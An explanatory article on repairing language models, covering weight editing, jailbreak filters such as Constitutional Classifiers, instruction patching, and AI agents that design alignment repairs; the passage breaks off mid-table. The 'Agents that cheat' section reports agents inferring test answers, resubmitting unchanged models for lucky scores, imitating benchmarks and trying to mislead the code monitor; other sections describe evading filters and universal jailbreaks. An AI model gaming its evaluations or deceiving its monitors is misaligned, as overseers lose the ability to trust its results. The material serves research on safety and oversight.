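Model editing changes some of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. The best-known methods are ROME and its successor MEMIT, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME relies on causal tracing, an experiment that finds where a model retrieves a fact. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers record its internal activations, then add noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answers correctly. They rerun the noisy version many times, each time restoring a few of the recorded activations. If the model then answers "Paris" again, those activations probably carry the fact. In the GPT models that Meng and colleagues studied, restoring activations had the largest effect in the middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

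Such a layer contains a weight matrix W that turns an input vector k (the key) into an output vector (the value). ROME treats the matrix as a lookup table, in which the key represents the Eiffel Tower and the value represents what the model knows about it. To move the tower to Rome, ROME finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Rome", then changes W so that the old key produces v*. In the simplest version of this update,

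new W = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v*, but the edit also changes the output for any other key q by (v* − Wk) × (k·q)/(k·k). If the fraction (k·q)/(k·k) is 0.1, the output for an unrelated fact shifts by a tenth of the intended change. ROME's full formula reduces this disturbance by accounting for which keys the model commonly uses. MEMIT makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers.

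Small disturbances can add up over many edits. If each edit moves an unrelated fact by 3% of an edit's size in a random direction, the typical total after 1,000 edits is √1,000 × 3%, or about 95% of an edit's size. That is about as far as a deliberate edit would move the fact.

### Why editing looked better than it was

Published tests of model editing typically reported success rates of about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six methods on ordinary factual questions that a model had answered wrongly. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, so edits could not accumulate. Even so, the edited Llama 2 7B answered correctly only 38.5% of the time on average. The rate was 58.5% with ROME and 55.2% with MEMIT.

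Most of the difference came from how researchers had scored the answers. In the usual test, the tester feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks its prediction of each next token, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. The tester also stops the model once its answer is as long as the correct one. In one example, the target answer was "April 1st", and the edited model continued, "ends at noon on April 2nd". Stopping after "April 1st" would have hidden the error. When Yang and colleagues let an edited Llama 3 8B generate text until it stopped on its own, ROME's success rate fell from 78.3% to 55.6%. Rewording the question also lowered ROME's success rate, from 58.5% to 41.1% on Llama 2.

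Editing did worst when corrections were made one after another, which is how they usually arrive. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate across methods and models was about 9%. For ROME and MEMIT it was at most 0.2%, and the models had lost nearly all the unrelated knowledge in the test. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, had the highest success rate, at 40.5%, but preserved at most about 20% of the unrelated knowledge. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate module, preserved all of it, but models edited this way answered only about 2% of the corrected questions correctly.

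Batching the edits improved MEMIT's results, which were best with all 1,000 edits in a single batch. But neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% on Llama 3 at any batch size Yang and colleagues tried. When they gave MEMIT 100 edits in five batches of 20, later batches undid many of the earlier corrections.

The experiments used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and they did not include AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to keep each edit from disturbing knowledge that should be preserved. Still, baggage rules change often, and the airline can put the current allowance in the assistant's instructions without changing its weights.

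### Turning one attack into a filter

A filter blocks certain requests or answers without changing the model. To build one quickly, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) started from one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model summarized how each example worked and wrote 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful goals. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter filter, on the imitations and on ordinary requests.

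On average across three guarded models, the filter cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of variants it had not seen, such as a request in Morse code instead of a simpler cipher, by 93.6%. Text patterns written by a language model also worked well against the original strategies but lost more of their effect on the variants. Producing more imitations of each attack helped a great deal.

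Peng and colleagues call the increase in refusals of ordinary requests minimal. But they note that the filter's harmless training examples came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as the test, which probably kept the increase small. The method also can't start until someone notices a successful attack. If a stranger gets a passenger's booking details from the airline's assistant and nobody finds out, the method has no example of that attack to imitate.

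### Turning written rules into a filter

Anthropic's filters start from written rules instead of observed attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) listed permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers on both. Programs then translated and reworded these examples and disguised them with known jailbreak techniques. The researchers trained one filter on this data to check requests and another to check answers as the protected model writes them, so that it can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic covers a new threat by changing the lists and generating new data.

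The company invited 405 people to attack an early version that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. One apparent success resulted from a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty did find one universal jailbreak.

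In automated tests, a more practical version blocked over 95% of new attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filters cheaper and harder to evade. Attackers had learned to disguise answers so that they looked harmless on their own, so the new filter reads each answer together with the request. A much cheaper check, called a linear probe, decides which conversations the filter needs to read. The probe computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's own internal activations, which takes about 377,000 operations per token for a model like Gemma 3 27B. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the filter, and the system then combines their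 scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × filter's score

The probe's and the filter's mistakes overlapped less than those of two filters, so combining the probe with the filter helped more than combining two filters. A panel of AI judges likewise helps only if its members make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost, relative to earlier filters | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
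|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate request and answer filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, filter if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

*Results from Cunningham and colleagues. A serious weakness is an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.*

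The 3.5% compares the new system's cost with that of the earlier filters, not with the cost of running the model. If those filters added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as they did in 2025, the new system would add less than 1%.

The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better protection. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the earlier rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and they would still have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Outside the bounty program, experts using automated tools also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two filters.

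Even an attack that gets past a filter may be less useful to the attacker, because disguising the text makes the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one such disguise and to 32.3% with another.

### Patching a written guide

Blocking a wrong answer with a filter doesn't supply the right one. If the airline's agent keeps booking passengers on the wrong connecting flights, someone has to tell it what to do differently. In *RESKILL*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this correction by having a language model revise the written guide, or skill, that an agent follows.

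In one test, an agent in a simulated house had to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. Instead it cooled an egg and kept examining the mug without picking it up. The system listed two possible causes, choosing the wrong object and failing to pick up the mug, and gave each a weight of 0.5. It then wrote several possible patches and noted which causes each would address. A patch that addressed only the first cause would score 0.5, while an instruction to pick up the mug before cooling it addressed both and scored 1. The system added that instruction to the guide, and the agent succeeded on its next attempt.

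If a patch fails, the system searches the latest attempt for new explanations and gives them more weight. If the mug patch had failed and the system had found one new explanation, with both old ones still plausible, the new one would have had a weight of 0.5 and the old ones 0.25 each.

| Test and model | Before repair | One patch per round, no comparison | RESKILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks), Qwen3 1.7B | 16.8% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
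| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3 4B | 80.7% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| TextCraft (crafting from recipes), Qwen3 1.7B | 21.1% | 28.5% | 30.7% |
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5 3B | 9.9% | 17.5% | 29.4% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3 4B | 47.4% | 48.1% | 50.7% |

*Tasks solved after up to seven rounds of repair on ALFWorld and four on TextCraft, from Deng and colleagues.*

On ALFWorld, asking for a patch and trying again achieved most of the gain. RESKILL beat that simpler method by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but more than half of that advantage came from one result, Qwen2.5 3B on TextCraft.

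These figures measure only how many tasks the agent eventually solved. Deng and colleagues retested each patch on the task that had failed and did not report its effect on other tasks. An instruction to always pick up an object before cooling it might help the agent cool a mug but make it perform worse on other tasks.

### Testing a patch before keeping it

*NLPG* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents Natural-Language Policy Gradients, a method for repairing agents that work in several steps, such as searching, summarizing and answering, each with its own instructions. A language model works backwards from a wrong final answer to find the step where the error arose, then writes a correction for that step. The method ranks corrections partly by how many separate failures support them.

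In one case, the agent had to name the occupation shared by Trey Anastasio and Glenn Bidmead. It found the right documents but answered "musician" instead of "guitarist". It answered correctly after receiving a correction to return the most specific occupation they shared.

New corrections to the agent's instructions take effect only if the agent does better on a separate set of examples without too many new failures. The final score comes from a third set of examples that was not used to write or choose the corrections.

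| Test | Qwen3 8B, before and after | GPT-4.1 Mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3% → 73.7% | 38.0% → 72.7% |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.9% → 44.0% | 47.8% → 58.0% |
| HoVer, checking claims against several documents | 35.3% → 59.3% | 46.3% → 59.3% |

*Results from Liu and colleagues.*

GEPA, an earlier method that rewrites an agent's prompts, averaged 51.1% on the three tests with Qwen3 8B, compared with 59.0% for the new method. Because the final examples were new, these results are better evidence of lasting improvement than RESKILL's. However, the examples within each test all came from a single benchmark, so the corrections may not help with a different kind of task.

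### When showing the mistake makes it worse

An easier approach is to leave the failed action and its error message in the agent's context and let it try again. Most agent software does this, but it can make the agent more likely to repeat the failed action. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, a fixed set of four possible actions and measured how likely each model was to choose one that would fail. The average probability was 0.06 before the model saw that action fail and 0.54 afterwards.

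To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the action. The probability of repeating the action still rose, and he attributes 83% of the effect to the models copying the action's text from the context. More detailed error messages made almost no difference.

He then let one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks.

| What happens after a failed action | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one |
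|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the action and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed actions | 58% | 24% |
| The agent sees a description of the error but not the action | 33% | 16% |
| The software deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
| The agent sees everything, but the software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% |

*Results from Gumaan.*

Deleting the failure from the context caused the most repetition because the model always chose its most likely action, so the same context led to the same choice. Blocking repeats stopped the loop but didn't solve more tasks. In one case, the model kept making the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added. The instruction not to repeat actions raised solved tasks from 10 to 14 but had no clear effect on repetition.

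The effect was weaker in larger models of the same family, and Gumaan did not test any model close in size to the leading ones. RESKILL probably avoids the problem because its agent starts each new attempt with a revised guide instead of a record of the failed attempt. A patch for a small model should describe the right action without quoting the wrong one.

### What a repair can break

None of these experiments compared the three kinds of repair on the same failure, but the methods differ in predictable ways.

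| | Editing the weights | Adding a filter | Changing the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast for one fact | Slower, because the developer has to generate data and train the filter | Fastest, often a few lines of text and a rerun |
| Undoing it | Easy with a saved copy of the model, but hard to remove one edit among many | Switch the filter off or restore the previous one | Delete the text |
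| Breadth | One fact, and often not every wording of the question | A whole class of requests or answers | One kind of task or one step in it |
| Main risk | Damage to unrelated facts and earlier edits | Refusing harmless requests | Worse results on tasks that already worked |

Each of these repairs therefore needs a regression test, which reruns cases that worked before the change. Liu and colleagues show why in a separate experiment on IFBench, in which a model revised its own answers. The revisions fixed 8 of 91 failed answers and spoiled 1 of 52 good ones. The overall effect depends on how often the model was already right:

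change in success rate = share of failures × fix rate − share of successes × break rate

The model started with 36% of its answers right, and the revisions added 4.9 points. A repair can break more answers in a system that already gets more of them right. With the same fix and break rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about 0.9 points, and the break-even point is about 82%. However, only one answer was spoiled, which is too few to estimate the break rate well. The model was also told to preserve what was right in the good answers, so a correction applied to every answer might do more damage.

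A regression test also has to be large enough to detect the damage a repair does. If a repair breaks 1% of previously working cases, a test of 100 such cases has a 63% chance of including at least one broken case, and a test of 300 has a 95% chance. Filters need far larger tests. If a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, the developer has to test about 6,000 harmless requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system's refusal rate by running it on a month of real traffic in a "shadow deployment", a trial in which a system's decisions do not affect users.

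What the airline should test depends on the repair. After editing the baggage allowance, it should ask about other rules in several wordings and let the model finish its answers. After adding a filter against leaks of booking details, it should try harmless requests that resemble the attacks, such as a customer asking about her own booking. After changing the instructions, it should rerun tasks the agent already handled well, including those that use the same step. It should also add each repaired failure to the test, because a later repair can bring an old failure back.

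## Experiments in which AI agents design the repair

In the experiments on repairing instructions, a model wrote the patches, but people had decided to make the repair by changing the instructions. AI agents can now choose the type of repair too. They read the research literature, devise a way to retrain the faulty model, run the training, and use the test results to plan their next attempt.

### Proposing, training and testing

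Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of agents ten failures to fix, one at a time, in small open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, social bias and claims that a source does not support. The researchers picked models that still had plenty of room to improve.

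Each team had five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Four other agents first surveyed the literature for them. Each agent in the team then chose a method and described it in a short paper before any results existed, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

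A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and posted the result for the whole team. The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve on but never saw the test questions. They repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours or until their scores stopped rising.

### Why every benchmark has to improve

The score on each benchmark is the "headroom closed", the share of the distance to a perfect score that the training covered:

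headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a benchmark has closed half of its headroom, the gap between its starting score and 100%. For each failure, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of headroom closed on each of the n benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of the n fractions.

Suppose there are three benchmarks for leaks of private information. Method A closes 90% of the headroom on two of them and 1% on the third, while method B closes 40% on each. A has the higher ordinary average, at about 60% to B's 40%. But A's geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 20%, while B's is still 40%. If A made no progress on the third benchmark, its geometric mean would be zero.

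Chen and colleagues also tested agents that had only one benchmark to improve. A team working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the headroom on its benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the headroom on a second prompt injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it left the model worse than before. Three other teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. Each team's best method improved that benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

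### Results on the ten failures

The best methods closed from 26% of the headroom for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, according to Anthropic's summary of the project. Chen and colleagues then ran several tests that the agents could not have optimized for.

They had held back one benchmark for each failure. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

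The strictest test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and tries to provoke bad behavior over several messages. Another model then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers had used the held-out benchmarks, but not Petri, to choose among the leading methods. Models trained with the chosen methods behaved better than the untrained models for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

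However, a higher place on the leaderboard did not always mean a better audit. For deception, the untrained model's average rating was 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard got 5.4, and the winning method got 5.7. For prompt injection, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, too few to show whether progress really stops in the middle of the leaderboard. But rising scores may not mean that a model is still getting safer.

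### What the capability check let through

To stop agents from fixing a failure by damaging the model's other abilities, Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and following precise instructions (IFEval). They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the untrained model's.

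This check is weak because each test has only 200 to 300 questions, so a model could lose 11 to 13 points and still pass. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method for reducing reward hacking, which closed the most headroom, also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. No single fall on IFEval is statistically clear, but if training had no effect on instruction following, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

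If an airline retrained its assistant this way, the assistant might therefore leak fewer booking details but fail more often to answer in the customer's language. The airline would need a test with thousands of questions, not 200, to detect a true loss of 3 points.

### Thirty ideas from human researchers

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 training methods for seven of the failures. The researchers trained models with these methods and scored the methods in the same way as the agents'.

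The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the headroom over several runs, while the methods of six human researchers closed an average of 20%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is much less fair than those figures suggest. The people could not test their ideas and try again, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. A method that fails on one benchmark scores zero, and a person's idea could fail because of a single mistake that a trial run would have revealed. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

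Averages also understate the best human work. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method for reducing deception did 20% better than the best human proposal, so the human method must have closed well over half of the headroom without any testing. The two methods were also very similar, as both used a form of consistency training to keep the model honest under pressure. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict everything.

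Choosing the best of many attempts also inflates the agents' score. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The held-out benchmarks and the Petri audits matter because a method that was merely lucky would probably not do well on them.

An earlier experiment let the human researchers iterate on their methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. They scored a method 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as when trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of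 the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was half a point, within the noise.

### Does human guidance help?

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, one per run, and told the agents to try the idea first and then improve it or move on. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving a team of five agents five different human ideas did not help either. The agents began with a wider range of methods but converged on the same few after about 20 attempts.

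Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents made faster progress and scored higher when each one had a different direction to explore. The two results are compatible because these directions were broad. When Wen and colleagues gave agents specific ideas written in advance by Claude, the agents performed much worse. Guidance may help most when it points agents in different directions without specifying exactly what to do.

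Left to themselves, the agents mostly followed the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of their methods for power seeking used preference pairs. To force two teams to be more original, Chen and colleagues had an AI judge reject familiar proposals. The resulting method for power seeking did much better in the Petri audit than the ordinary one, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

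### Which freedoms the agents needed

In another experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could change.

| What the agents could use | Headroom closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, public datasets only | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, any data they could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
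| Anything | 26.4% |

*Results from Chen and colleagues, with one run in each row.*

Letting the agents change the training objective made a large difference, but letting them build data had no clear effect. When the agents had no restrictions, most of their methods also adjusted the frozen copy's internal activations to make its answers less sycophantic, which gave the trained model a better example to match.

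Removing the shared forum, where agents could read one another's results, lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1% after 150 attempts. This is weak evidence, because repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than that drop.

### Ten failures at once

Fixing one failure separately could make another worse. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two larger experiments, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, in which 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. The average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 in the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 in the larger one.

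Reducing one harmful behavior rarely made another worse. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a rule against making any of the ten behaviors significantly worse rejected only two of 340 attempts. Over-refusal was a much bigger problem and contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Without a check for it, the agents' top result would have been an attempt that scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best attempt that passed all the checks scored 21.6.

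The jailbreak teams that each worked on a single benchmark had the same difficulty. On HarmBench, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. One of the rejected models in these experiments answered only 6% of harmless requests.

### Repairing a stronger model

To help align future models, agents will have to work on models more capable than themselves. As an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by one general index. This version had received some initial training on desirable behavior but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent could write training data but not change the training method.

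In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 datasets. The best one had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data, and closed 65% of the headroom in a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

Anthropic describes the agent's dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. This comparison is too generous, since the production procedure has to deal with far more than ten failures. The agent had also spent 60 hours improving its score on the same audit that produced the final figure, so a new test would probably show a larger gap between the two models. No one checked whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Still, the result suggests that a small dataset, even one written by a weaker model, can fix much of what a given audit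 measures.

### Agents that cheat

An agent scored by a test has an incentive to exploit flaws in it. Wen and colleagues tried to design their tasks to resist this, but their agents found several shortcuts the researchers had not predicted. Some agents inferred correct test answers from changes in their scores between submissions. Others trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions and kept the one that happened to score highest. Limiting submissions stopped this only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

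Chen and colleagues closed some of these routes by having agents submit a trained model instead of a list of answers. After the runs, an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. With noise of 3 points, the best score from five such submissions would be about 3.5 points too high on average. In ten attempts, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some attempts involved more than one of these methods.

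Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. But the 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most cases, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, though a later model may not. A developer can guard against lucky submissions without reading any reasoning, by training several copies of the model with the winning method and scoring each on new questions.

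### Repeating the repair as attacks change

Chen and colleagues' benchmarks stayed the same throughout each run, whereas real attackers invent new methods. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks a model, repairs it, and then attacks the repaired version.

In each round, three automated attack programs collect prompts that make the current model give harmful answers. The system then runs short trials that pair each source of attacks with each of several known training methods. The two most promising combinations go on to full training, and the system adjusts them if the results are poor. For example, if the model refuses too many harmless requests, the system adds harmless requests that resemble the attacks.

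A new version replaces the current model only if it passes all three conditions of a gate:

- attacks succeed less often than against the current model
- the share of harmless requests it answers is no more than 3 points below the original model's
- its score for following instructions is no more than 3 points below the original model's

The last two conditions refer to the original model because if each round could lose 3 points compared with the round before, three rounds could lose 9. When no candidate passes, the system keeps the current model and stops.

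In one round on the model Qwen3.6-27B, the short trials favored attacks from a program called JailbreakSkill. Full training on those attacks lowered the model's instruction-following score from 98% to 92%, so the gate rejected the result. The system then trained the rejected version with reinforcement learning, which raised the score to 96% and cut the success rate of attacks that hijack the model's reasoning from 26% to 4%. The gate accepted this version.

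The agent in this system has much less freedom than Chen and colleagues' agents, because it chooses among options that the researchers programmed in advance. It is GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026.

### An unfamiliar attack

Zheng and colleagues tested four models, which went through one to three successful rounds before the system stopped. The most informative test is X-Teaming, the multi-message attack program, because it was not used in training. Its average success rate against the four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. For comparison, it succeeded 56.69% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of four leading models they also tested.

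| | Qwen3.6 27B | Ministral 3 14B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Safin-1 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 11.1% → 0.5% | 85.2% → 2.6% | 35.2% → 0.7% | 2.1% → 0.4% |
| Attack success, X-Teaming | 80.5% → 17.0% | 100% → 27.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 64.8% → 43.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 96.0% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 93.2% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |
| Following instructions, IFEval | 94.5% → 93.2% | 86.5% → 84.8% | 95.8% → 93.7% | 90.1% → 88.3% |
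| Science questions, GPQA | 83.8% → 86.9% | 71.2% → 66.2% | 87.4% → 88.4% | 72.2% → 73.7% |

*Results before and after repair, from Zheng and colleagues.*

X-Teaming's success rate fell much further than the 8 to 10 points that Self-RedTeam achieved, though on different models.

Zheng and colleagues did not remove parts of their system one at a time, so it's unclear which part produced the improvement. MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, alone lowered X-Teaming's success rate on Qwen to 17.0%, the same as the full system, but left it at 97.5% on DeepSeek and 78.6% on Ministral. Much of the value of searching for a recipe may therefore come from avoiding methods that don't work on a particular model. MAGIC also made Qwen and Ministral refuse more harmless requests than the full system did.

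GPT-4o judged whether attacks succeeded, both when the system chose and trained models and in the final tests. Some of the improvement could therefore come from answers that GPT-4o wrongly rated as safe. It scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so an answer with some forbidden content could count as a successful defense. The same rule applied to the comparison models, but they had not been trained against this judge.

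The gate also did not measure reasoning or knowledge, so Ministral lost 5 points on science questions and 3 on a general knowledge test without violating any condition. The gate is noisy as well, since its standard version uses only 50 harmless requests. If the original model answered all 50, the gate allows one refusal, so a new model that refuses 5% of harmless requests would still pass about 28% of the time. Some of those 50 requests and some of the gate's instruction-following questions also appear in the final test, so the final scores for these abilities are probably slightly too favorable. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and add that results from single runs do not establish statistical significance.

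### What people still decided

The agents in these experiments did much of the work of inventing and testing repairs, but in both projects people chose which failures to fix. Chen and colleagues selected the benchmarks by hand, reading about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each to check that the labels were right and that the questions provoked the intended behavior. They also wrote the rules against copying and cheating. Zheng and colleagues chose the attack programs, the training methods and the gate's limits.

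These decisions determined what counted as a repair. Researchers cannot easily foresee which benchmark will lead to a general repair, so Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations.

Benchmarks also exist only for failures that people have already noticed, so repair agents, like automated attackers, are little help with harms that nobody has described.

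### Errors that reviewers cannot see

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could make people confident in a dangerous model even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is consistently wrong. One such task is judging whether a few experiments show that a very capable model will behave well after release, because nobody can safely check that judgment by letting the model do serious harm.

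They give several reasons why reviewers might miss more errors in agents' work than in people's. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Agents can also produce far more research than anyone has time to read, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

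Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that hides the fault, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions because they had the same training.

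In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light, until experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety cannot count on this, because the event that exposes the error might be the release of a dangerous model.

In the first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner replied that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a repair works. In the later version, they say more carefully that evaluations chosen in advance decide this, and they drop "reliably" from the title and limit its claim to well-characterized failures. They also accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge.

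The reply is sound for the failures they studied, where a bad repair can show up on a held-out benchmark or in an audit. But people still have to decide whether a benchmark for deception measures the deception they care about. AI judges also grade some of the benchmarks and all of the Petri audits. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far the method can extend. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people set the targets now, but expect the danger to grow when agents begin to design the measures as well as optimize for them.

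They see two main ways to train agents for work that people cannot judge. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over, but nobody can directly confirm that it has. The other is to divide a hard judgment into easier ones, which leaves the problem of combining answers whose errors are related. To measure how serious the danger is, they suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Reviewers who don't know the solutions would judge the agents' work, and comparing it with the known results would show how many errors the reviewers missed.

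## Published training recipes: how much human input remains

In the experiments on automated repair, people chose the failures and the tests, and agents did most of the remaining work. Developers' reports on their released models describe a similar division of labor in ordinary training. Models now write nearly all the example answers, while people still supply many of the questions, some of the preferences and most of the standards for judging.

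### From human comparisons to generated data

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat (2023) on over 1.4 million human comparisons. A year later, NVIDIA used about 20,000 human-annotated examples to turn Nemotron-4 340B into an assistant, and models generated over 98% of the data for its fine-tuning and preference training.

That percentage understates what people contributed. About half of the human-annotated examples came from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to filter and rank generated answers. About 10,000 human-rated examples therefore influenced a far larger dataset.

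In a 2024 post in his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert wrote that most people did not consider Nemotron-4 as strong as Meta's Llama 3.1. He estimated, partly from rumors, that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for the final Llama 3.1 model alone. Later that year, Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, relied much more on automated feedback to train Tülu 3. An AI judge labelled roughly 300,000 preference pairs, and programs checked the answers to tasks such as mathematics problems.

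Three reports illustrate more recent practice: *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

| Model | Prompts | Example answers | Preferences and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Mostly OpenAI's customers | Contractors, for about 13,000 prompts | Contractors' rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
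| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | Mostly annotators | Annotators, about 27,500 | Over 1.4 million human comparisons |
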